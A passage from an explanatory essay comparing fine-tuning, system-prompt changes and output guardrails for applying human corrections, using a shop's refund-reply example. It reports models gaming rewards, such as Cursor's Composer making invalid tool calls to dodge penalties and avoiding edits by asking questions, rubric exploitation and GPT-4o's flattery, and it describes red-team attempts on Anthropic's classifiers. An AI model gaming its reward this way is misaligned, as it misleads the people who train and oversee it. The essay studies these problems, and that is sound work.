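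But the overlap also makes it easier for DPO to go wrong. The third row of the table has the same loss as the worked example, even though the corrected reply has become less likely than it was before training. When two replies share most of their words, making the bad one less likely can easily make the good one less likely too. One precaution is to add the SFT loss on the corrected text, which rises if that text becomes less likely.

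Another disadvantage is that the better answer may not sound like the model, as the onPanda study found for hand-edited text. If the human wording wins in every pair, a reward model could learn to reward the reviewer's style regardless of content. Mixing in pairs where the model wrote both answers should reduce this risk.

The label is also less certain than it looks. A labeler comparing two sampled answers might choose either one, but in an edited pair, the edit is always labeled as the improvement. Kreutzer and colleagues found that people rewrote translations that were already accurate and fluent, and preference training would treat those originals as bad examples.

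### When the score rises and the quality falls

The strongest objection to reward models is that they only approximate the quality of an answer, and training favors the answers they overrate. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error. The answer with the highest of a thousand scores is probably good, but its score is probably also too high. If quality and error vary equally, then on average only half of its score advantage over a typical answer reflects better quality.

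This kind of error only makes the gains smaller than they look, but in practice the answers also get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold scores. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained language models to score well on the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called over-optimization.

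For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants for a given reward model. The a term is the early gain, and the b term is the loss that eventually overtakes it. The KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off in their experiments. It had the same effect as stopping the training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

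More data helped only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the reward models were hardly better than chance, and going over the same data four times didn't help. This matters for an organization with a few hundred corrections, even though today's models are much better to begin with.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer should optimize with a given amount of data. They concluded that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

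√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization stops helping and risks making answers worse. They tested the effect of M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. For their smallest reward model, the √log M curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and a straight line explained 57.1%. A plain log M curve explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the growth is clearly slow. If the gain is proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%.

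Rubrics have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on medical questions, with a cheap model as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model also graded the trained model's answers on a separate medical test. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge on the same test climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. General criteria such as "well-organized" are easy to exploit, because a model can satisfy them by starting every answer with a bulleted summary.

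Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always earns a reward. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's average score on the science questions from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, which slowed the decline but did not stop it.

DPO leaves out the reward model but still has the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, judged answers by how often GPT-4 preferred them to the answers in the dataset. They found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fit the results for DPO and similar methods.

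### Stopping and collecting fresh judgments

Defenders of preference learning reply that developers can stop training before the decline, collect new judgments on the model's latest answers, and retrain the reward model. If the model has learned to open every answer with a pointless summary, reviewers will now see those summaries and mark them down. Ouyang and colleagues already described repeating the cycle this way, although most of their comparisons came from the SFT models.

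Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the reply over four rounds, with preferences on 1,000 instructions in each. In the first round, the gold score became negative when the model moved too far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances. The best approach trained each new reward model on the data from all rounds and restarted the language model from the SFT version every time.

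The reply only partly succeeds, because gains flattened after about three rounds and some over-optimization remained. Restarting also mattered a great deal. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead, an over-optimized model often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The experiment used simulated judgments and a language model with only 410 million weights, so the number of useful rounds may differ with human judgments or larger models.

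The developer still has to know when to stop training, and the reward model's score doesn't help because it keeps rising. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using human judgments that are kept out of training. An organization whose staff already review outputs can set some of those reviews aside for this. Its staff also produce fresh corrections on the current model as part of their normal work, so repeated rounds of training cost it much less than they cost a developer who has to buy every batch of corrections.

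### Learning from what users do

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models from live use many times faster than this. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on these choices. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

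0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The user's decision to accept or reject the suggestion supplies the reward, so this method doesn't need a reward model. The method requires data from the current model, and Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

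The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. That is valuable in an editor, but unlike a correction, a rejection doesn't show what the programmer wanted instead.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) report that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

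They also found two ways the model earned reward without doing better work. Composer has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally threw out training examples with invalid calls. The model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, to escape the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing was falling sharply when the team noticed and changed the reward.

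Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each of these tricks works as a bug report. This is convincing for faults that users notice quickly, but less so for a security hole that nobody discovers for months, or for behavior that users enjoy, such as the flattery OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o in 2025.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) used what people write in ordinary conversations, which is closer to a reviewer's comment. They analyzed a million conversations with ChatGPT and found that 26.5% of user messages gave feedback on an earlier answer or refined the request, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. They had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer in line with the user's message, then trained on the rewrite and the original as a DPO pair. The training also included a short summary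 of each user's general preferences.

A model judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The model's win rate was 32.5% before training and 52.0% after. It also reached 46.3% when the rewriting model saw neither the old answer nor the user's feedback, so most of the gain came from training on second attempts. Including the old answer and the feedback added only 5.7 points. Training on feedback from 1,268 users gave better results than training on the same amount from 10 users.

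Jin and colleagues also ran SFT on the better answers from the same pairs. It did worse than preference training, which they attribute to the lack of bad examples. Their method gained 23.4 points on the tests with real users' requests when the data was filtered for quality, but only 2.5 points without filtering. Users change their minds, ask for harmful things and complain about good answers, so the filter discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. Even learning from live conversations therefore depended on a previously trained reward model.

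## The case for changing the system prompt

Adding a sentence such as "The refund period is 30 days" to the system prompt makes the right number more likely in every later conversation about refunds. The shop can add it on the day the correction arrives. If the sentence causes trouble, the shop can delete it, and the model will behave as it did before. Undoing a training run is harder, because restoring the old weights also removes every other fix from that run.

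Changing the prompt also works where training is impossible. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *GEPA* that many developers can't train the largest or best models. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) write in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that training a separate model for every user would cost too much, and that fine-tuning can undo the safety assurances from a model's pre-release testing. They also point out that people can read and correct an instruction.

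An instruction can also include a reason, such as that the model can't promise a refund because the returns team inspects every item first. A model trained on corrected replies has to infer this from many examples.

### Turning an edit into an instruction

Before writing an instruction, the developer should find out where "60 days" came from. If the assistant's input included an old copy of the returns policy, the shop should replace that copy. Correcting it in the system prompt instead would give the model two conflicting policies, and it would sometimes follow the old one. If the policy was missing or the model misread it, an instruction makes sense. The table shows four instructions that a developer might write after reading the refund edit.

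| Instruction | Effect on later conversations |
|---|---|
| "If a customer's kettle has stopped working, say that the refund period is 30 days." | Too narrow. The assistant may still tell the owner of a broken toaster that the period is 60 days. |
| "Never make promises to customers." | Too broad. The assistant may stop confirming delivery dates. |
| "Always explain the full returns process," in a prompt that already has the line "Answer in no more than 25 words." | In conflict with another line. The reviewer's own reply has 42 words. |
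| "Customers can request a refund within 30 days of purchase. The returns team inspects every item before deciding, so explain how to send the item back, and don't promise a refund the team hasn't approved." | Covers every product and includes the reason. |

Stating the reason helps the model handle cases the prompt doesn't list. If a customer asks for a guaranteed replacement, the model can infer that the inspection has to come first there too. If the returns team has already approved a refund, the model can confirm it, which a bare "never promise a refund" would discourage.

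The 25-word limit may also have made the original reply so curt. If so, deleting the line that sets the limit would fix the tone better than adding another line.

The developer can then test the new prompt on stored inputs. These should include the conversations that reviewers corrected, as well as some that they left unchanged to check whether the instruction damages good replies. Each input needs several runs because the replies vary.

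Doing all this by hand becomes slow once there are hundreds of corrections, many of which overlap. Instead, people can comment and a model can rewrite the prompt. Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025) tested such a method in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*. In each round, a person or a model comments on 10 conversations, and a second model rewrites the prompt using those comments and those from earlier rounds. It writes two versions, and the one that scores better goes into the next round.

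One experiment tested this on database queries, with a model writing the comments and users revealing what they wanted bit by bit. Changing the system prompt raised average accuracy across five models from 33% to 48%. Accuracy was 74% when users stated the whole request at once, so the better prompt recovered a little over a third of the accuracy lost when they didn't.

### How GEPA searches for a better prompt

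GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, automates the whole cycle. It begins with a simple prompt and repeats four steps:

1. It runs the system with one of its current prompts on a few tasks and records the inputs, any reasoning, the outputs and the scores.
2. A language model reads this record, diagnoses in words what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt.
3. The system runs the same tasks again with the revised prompt. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the revision.
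4. If the score does improve, GEPA tests the revised prompt on a separate set of cases and adds it to the pool.

GEPA uses scores on individual test cases to choose which prompt to revise. It finds the best score that any prompt has achieved on each case and keeps the prompts that hold at least one of these records, unless another prompt matches or beats them on every case. It then picks one at random, favoring prompts that hold more records. If one prompt handles refunds best and another handles delivery questions best, GEPA can revise either. A search that always revised the prompt with the better average would abandon the other, along with any useful instructions in it. On four tasks, GEPA's selection method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

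Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights by comparing several answers to the same input. Both started from Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at each task.

| Task | Score at the start | After GRPO | After GEPA | Runs allowed for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
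| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
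| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer runs, and it used most of those runs only to check candidate prompts. It learned from between 79 and 737 runs. Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's advantage to richer feedback. GRPO reduces each run to one number, whereas the model that revises GEPA's prompts can read an error message or a list of failed criteria.

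That makes the method well suited to corrections. The comment "we can't promise refunds," for example, is the kind of text the revising model needs. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using people's written explanations as feedback, though the feedback in these experiments came from functions built for each benchmark.

The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also worked on another model. Used unchanged, they raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A company that switches providers can therefore keep much of the improvement from its prompt, but it loses the improvement from fine-tuning.

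These are small models from 2025. GRPO clearly won on AIME, perhaps because competition mathematics depends mainly on skill, while most of the other tasks depend more on knowing what the system should do, which a prompt can explain.

### When prompt optimization fails

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, looked for a more precise explanation. An optimizer has to tell good prompts from bad ones by their scores, and those scores differ for two reasons:

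variance of the scores = variance from random responses + real variance among prompts

If each reply has a chance p of being right, and the developer samples M replies, the first part of the variance is about p(1 − p)/M. Suppose the shop scores each prompt on 20 replies, and each reply has a 50% chance of passing. The standard deviation of the score is √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points. The scores of two equally good prompts will often differ by that much, so the optimizer may keep a worse prompt over a better one. With 500 replies, the standard deviation falls to about 2 points.

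The real differences between prompts were much larger than this noise on IFBench but smaller than it on AIME. In their tests with a model half the size of Qwen3 8B, GEPA improved results on IFBench but not on AIME.

Adding more varied cases can make it harder to find a better prompt. A prompt that helps with one mathematics problem may hurt with another, so on a large set all prompts end up with similar average scores. Optimizing for all 30 AIME problems from 2024 brought no improvement, although optimizing for single problems from that set sometimes worked. *p1* therefore keeps only the few cases on which prompts' scores differ most. Two problems were enough to produce a prompt that also helped on other reasoning tests.

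Corrections about refund periods or tone are probably more like IFBench, since a good rule helps with many conversations in the same way. But a prompt that has to handle refund requests, product advice and complaints could run into the same difficulty seen with AIME.

Another limit is the model that writes the prompts, because being good at a task evidently doesn't make a model good at writing instructions for it. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 9 billion weights to write prompts after reading ten of another model's attempts. On a set of puzzles, its prompts led to 52% accuracy, compared with 45% for prompts by the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The trained model also beat GEPA running on GPT-5.6 Sol, both on the puzzles and on a set of hard reasoning problems, but GEPA did better on a planning test (51% against 47%).

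In the same study, models that revised their own prompts gained at most 3 points, except for one that started with very weak prompts. Many questions also had the same outcome whatever the prompt, and removing them cut some training sets by up to half.

Lin and colleagues mention a deeper limit from earlier theoretical work: a prompt can draw out skills the model learned in training but can't add new ones. An instruction can supply a fact such as the 30-day period, but if the model often miscounts the days between two dates, telling it to count carefully may not help much.

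### Storing a preference with its context

If different inputs need different instructions, one solution is to store each instruction with the kind of input it came from. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues do this with edits alone. Their general framework, PRELUDE, infers a user's preferences from past edits, describes them in words and adds the description to the prompt. The aim is to reduce the total edit distance over time. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

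1. It converts the new input into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and finds the closest stored inputs (five in the best-performing versions).
2. A language model merges the preferences stored with those inputs into one description, which goes into the prompt.
3. The user edits the reply. If the edit is large, a language model infers a preference that would explain it, and CIPHER stores this with the vector. If the edit is tiny, CIPHER stores the description it has just used, since that evidently worked.

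From the refund edit, CIPHER might store the description "apologizes first, explains the process, makes no promises". It would reuse this description for a message about a broken toaster, but probably not for a question about pan sizes.

GPT-4 simulated the user in the tests, with preferences that depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a playful style for news articles. CIPHER wasn't given the type and had to rely on similarity between documents. Over 200 rounds, it reduced the total edit distance by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. A system given the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%.

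When the system inferred a single preference from all the edits, regardless of context, the simulated user had to edit summaries 20% to 35% more than with no learning. A developer who turns every correction into a rule for all conversations risks the same result. For emails, where the preferences had more in common, a single preference helped, though less than CIPHER.

The model has to guess the reason for each edit, and the preferences it inferred were often wrong. For summaries, the inferred preference was closer to the true preference for that document type than to those for other types only about half the time, compared with 20% by chance. In a small test, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73% of the pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to one from a system that put similar past edits directly into the prompt.

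### Scope and assignment

Comments remove some of the guessing. Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes a product that answers questions about a company's documents and learns from experts' comments. In its example, a user asks how to get the week from a date in SQL, a database language with several dialects. The assistant suggests the function weekofyear(), which works in MySQL and MariaDB. But the company's users work with PostgreSQL, which lacks that function, so an expert comments that the answer should be compatible with PostgreSQL.

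The system now has to decide when the comment applies, which Databricks calls scoping. The comment should affect every later question about SQL, but not a question about which Python library to use for a chart. The product stores all comments and retrieves the relevant ones for each new question. CIPHER also retrieves by similarity, but the scope of an expert's comment is often fairly clear from its wording.

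The system also has to decide which of its parts to change. Databricks calls this assignment. The product writes a search query, retrieves documents and then writes an answer. When someone later asks for the difference between two dates in SQL, the comment has to change the search query as well as the answer. Otherwise, the model may receive only MySQL documentation and have to write PostgreSQL code without the relevant documentation. With the refund edit, the shop should fix the search if it keeps finding an old returns policy, but the promise of a refund is a fault in how the assistant writes its answers.

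Databricks tested the product on questions about its own documentation and used language models to judge the answers. With 32 comments, adherence to the experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80% on questions that had received no comments. Completeness, which measures agreement with a reference answer, rose by 12 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that a few comments can affect many later answers, but it comes from the company that sells the product. Its researchers also wrote the comments from the same list of expectations they used for scoring. Experts in a real company would probably be less consistent and leave some expectations unsaid. The competing systems received no comments, so the study doesn't show whether retrieval worked better than pasting all 32 comments into the prompt.

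### Following many instructions at once

One worry about this method is that every correction adds a line to the prompt, and models follow long lists of instructions less reliably than short ones.

Language models can now follow many more instructions at once than they could in 2025. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known early test, IFScale, in which models wrote a business report that had to include up to 500 given words. With all 500, the best model included 68% of them, and models tended to favor earlier instructions. When the software company Arize repeated the test for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* in 2026, newer models included all 500 words, and GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000.

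Including a word is an easy instruction, though, and 99% is less impressive when the model must follow every instruction. If a model follows each of k instructions with probability q, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability qᵏ.

| Reliability of each instruction | All 5 followed | All 20 followed | All 80 followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 45% |
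| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 92% |

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that failures are nearly independent. She gave 15 models up to 12 instructions from a set of 36 types, all of which a program could check. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model, the chance of meeting every instruction fell below half at seven instructions. For 12 of the models, that happened at three or fewer. Asking the models to plan first didn't help, and letting them correct themselves or try five times added only one or two instructions to what they could handle.

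Many of her instructions, such as never using a certain letter or writing a sentence that correctly reports its own length, are much harder to follow than a shop's rules. As the list grew, compliance fell most for instructions that a model had to keep track of throughout the text, while it held up well for simple ones such as including a given word. This suggests that a model with a long prompt should be more reliable at stating the 30-day period than at keeping to a word limit.

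In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested longer lists of rules, mostly about words to use or avoid in a short essay. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, in 24% with 40, and in none with 80. The other four models also fell to about zero with 80 rules. Formatting the rules as bullets, plain text, prose or tables made little consistent difference. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth, so developers have to test placement on the model they use.

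Some failures come from conflicts between instructions. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) randomly combined up to 20 instructions. Given one instruction, models followed it about 96% of the time. Given twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. In one case, GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction to answer in JSON, a strict data format. This made it break four others, such as one that required a heading, and nothing warned the user.

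Vasileva removed incompatible combinations beforehand, so conflicts can't explain her results. A developer can remove conflicts by editing the prompt, but small failure rates will still add up.

Anand and Chattaraj also had a model rewrite each list once, merging overlapping instructions and noting which ones take priority in a conflict. With 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite led GPT-5-mini to follow 11 percentage points more of them and Gemini 3 points more, but it made no reliable difference for Sonnet. Such a rewrite takes little work and is worth doing for the small models that many companies use to save money.

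### Retrieving only the relevant instructions

Defenders of the method reply that the model doesn't need every instruction in every conversation. CIPHER and the Databricks product both keep what they have learned in a store outside the prompt and retrieve only what seems relevant, so the store can grow to thousands of comments while each prompt stays short.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that scope matters. Models wrote documents with instructions that applied either to one section or to the whole text. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on single-section instructions and 0.71 on whole-text instructions, even though the whole-text tasks had far fewer instructions. Adding instructions for other sections had little effect on the strongest models but a clear effect on the small GPT-5 nano. This suggests that, for strong models, the number of instructions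 that apply to the same piece of text matters more than the total in the prompt.

Irrelevant text can still do harm. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. Adding remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, because the model began copying the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. GEPA had searched for the worst possible remarks, so ordinary clutter should do much less damage. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) suggests that the documents a company adds to ground the model's answers also compete with instructions for its attention. Retrieving fewer instructions won't make those documents shorter.

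With retrieval, the system may also fail to find the comment it needs. If it finds the right comment 95% of the time, and the model follows it 95% of the time when it does, the fix works in about 90% of cases. The shop should therefore keep its few universal rules, such as not promising refunds, in the prompt permanently and retrieve only the specific ones.

Retrieval also can't reduce the number of rules that apply to a reply. If a refund reply has to satisfy eight rules, a perfect search will return all eight, and the model still has to follow them all at once. The developer can merge some of them, train others into the weights, or enforce the most important ones with a check outside the model.

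## The case for checking outputs outside the model

Training and instructions make a bad reply less likely, but they can't rule it out. Suppose the shop's assistant writes 100,000 refund replies a year and, even with a better system prompt, promises an unapproved refund in 1,000 of them (1%). If a separate check stops 95% of those false promises before customers see them, 50 still get through.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) mentions the case of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. When a single bad reply can be expensive, improving the average reply is not enough.

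A guardrail checks the text itself, so it still applies after the provider updates the model or when a customer talks the assistant out of its instructions. The shop can test the guardrail on stored replies, make it stricter or looser, and log every decision for audit. It is much harder to find out why a trained model did or didn't promise a refund.

The figure of 50 applies only if the check's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the same model writes the replies and checks them, it may misread the returns policy both times and let more promises through.

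### Rules, classifiers and models that read a policy

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule in ordinary program code, which is fast, costs little to run, and gives the same result every time. But a rule that matches words can easily misclassify a reply because it doesn't account for meaning. For example, a rule that holds any reply with a number of days other than 30 would catch the incorrect "Refunds are 60 days", but it would also hold the correct "You bought it 21 days ago, so you are still in time."

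Fixed rules work best on facts a program can verify. For example, a shop can set its payment system to reject any refund that the returns team hasn't approved. Its AI assistant then can't pay out the money, though it can still promise a customer the refund.

A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to score how likely a new text is to be bad. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers traditionally collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content for this. The classifier has to infer the policy behind the labels from the examples alone. Such classifiers are quick and cheap to run, but they have to be retrained when the policy changes.

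Developers can also give a language model a written policy and ask it whether a text violates that policy. This takes more time and computing power, but they can change the policy by editing a document.

An organization usually needs its own check for its rules. Hoover and colleagues tested guard models on company policies with rules such as "Do not give discounts". LlamaGuard3, which Meta built for standard categories of harm, scored 13.1% on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. The model that Hoover and colleagues trained on thousands of different policies scored 73.1%.

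The shop can turn the comment "we can't promise refunds" into any of the three kinds of check.

| Kind of check | What the shop makes from the correction | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Hold any reply containing "you'll get your money" or a similar phrase, unless the order record shows an approved refund | Misses "your cash is on its way" |
| Trained classifier | The original reply with the label "bad", the corrected reply with the label "good", and many variants of both | Unreliable on promises unlike its examples |
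| Model with a written policy | A definition of a promise, with examples of what is and isn't allowed | May misapply the exception for approved refunds |

The two replies make a useful pair for the classifier because both discuss a refund for the same kettle. A classifier that flagged every mention of refunds would get one of them wrong.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that the written policy include instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and four to six short borderline examples. The shop's policy might look like this:

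| Part of the policy | Wording |
|---|---|
| Instructions | "Return 1 if the reply violates this policy and 0 if it does not. If the order record is missing, return ESCALATE." |
| Definitions | "A promise is any statement that the customer will get money back. A refund is approved only if the order record says so." |
| Violates | "The reply promises a refund that is not approved." |
| Doesn't violate | "The reply explains how to request a refund, says that the returns team will decide, or confirms an approved refund." |
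| Examples | 1: "Send it back and you'll get your money." 0: "Our returns team will inspect it and tell you whether we can refund you." |

The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually" because they are ambiguous. The check also needs the order record as input. Without it, the check can't distinguish a false promise from a true one, even with a perfect policy.

### What to do with a flagged answer

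The system can block a flagged answer and show a standard message, which is safe but doesn't help the customer. It can have a model rewrite the answer, or tell the assistant what was wrong and let it try again. It can also send the case to a person.

Retrying works better when the check explains its decision. Hoover and colleagues had their guard model explain each violation to a small language model, which then revised its answer. The share of answers that followed a test's instructions rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Three other guard models brought no improvement. The shop should check the new answer too, and after one or two failures it should probably hand the conversation to a person.

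Another option is to have a less capable model answer when a check flags a request, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Users can turn this fallback off, in which case the conversation pauses and they can reword the request. Users should know when a check has affected a response. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it had hidden one of Fable 5's checks from users, called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the check visible.

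These actions all come too late if the customer has already read the reply. The shop can hold each reply until the check finishes, which adds a delay, or use a check that can stop a reply while the model is still writing it. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower checks in the background while the user keeps reading. Background checks are reasonable for many kinds of content, but not for a fault that must never reach a user.

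### Why most flags can be wrong

Serious faults are usually rare, so even a good check can raise more false alarms than correct ones. If 0.1% of a million answers are bad, a check that catches 95% of the bad answers but also flags 0.5% of the good ones will raise 950 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Good answers | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
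| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,945 flags are right, or 16%. In general, the share of correct flags is

pc / [pc + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of answers that are bad, c is the share of bad answers the check catches, and f is the share of good answers it flags. When p is this small, f matters most. Catching every bad answer would only raise the share of correct flags to 17%, while halving the wrongful flags would raise it to 28%.

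Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the assistant tries again, a wrongful flag adds a few seconds' delay. If a person spends two minutes on each flag, the shop needs about 198 hours of review per million answers. If the system blocks every flagged answer, it withholds about five good answers for every bad one.

The developer can change these numbers by moving the threshold, the score above which the check flags an answer. A lower threshold catches more bad answers but also flags more good ones. The other two rows of this table show what might happen at different thresholds.

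| Threshold | Bad answers caught | Good answers flagged | Bad answers missed | Wrongful flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 2% | 10 | 19,980 | 5% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 50 | 4,995 | 16% |
| High | 80% | 0.05% | 200 | 500 | 62% |

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed promise costs the shop $200 and a wrong flag costs $2 of staff time, the middle threshold costs about $20,000 per million answers, and the other two cost more than $40,000 each. If a missed promise costs $2,000 instead, the low threshold is the cheapest, even though 95% of its flags are wrong.

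### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for a trained guardrail on its Claude models. The guardrail is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a fault that clearly must not happen even once. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they turned written rules into labelled examples:

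1. They wrote a "constitution", which lists restricted content, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry.
2. Language models wrote requests and answers for each category, then translated and paraphrased them to add variety.
3. The team trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers, and included ordinary harmless conversations to reduce wrongful flags.

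The answer classifier updates its score at every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get past an early version, and none found an approach that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content. To choose thresholds, they now set limits on how many harmless requests the system could refuse, then picked the thresholds that stopped the most attacks within those limits. This method is practical when nobody can say how much harm a missed fault would do. The new version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The share of ordinary traffic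 refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions, as expected, since those look most like the restricted ones.

The 95% figure comes from automated attacks, which may be easier to stop than attacks by determined people. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty program found one approach that worked across many questions.

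Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system stronger while using much less compute. They replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmful only in context. They also added a lightweight first check that screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a closer look instead of a refusal.

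In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, the numbers Claude already calculates while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of conversations, and their final scores combined the probe's score with the classifier's. The two make fairly different mistakes, so they do better together than either does alone.

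A first stage helps by raising the share of bad answers among those the second stage checks. In the base-rate example, 1,000 of the million answers are bad, or 0.1%. If the first stage passed on 55,000 answers, including 990 of the bad ones, that share would rise to 1.8%.

| System | Computing cost of the checks (earlier design = 100) | Serious failures per 100,000 test attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
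|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in computing is large and clear, and Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run the model. The evidence on failures is weaker. Testers found 13 serious failures in the earlier design and only one in the final system, but one failure is too little evidence to conclude that the final system is safer than the two versions before it.

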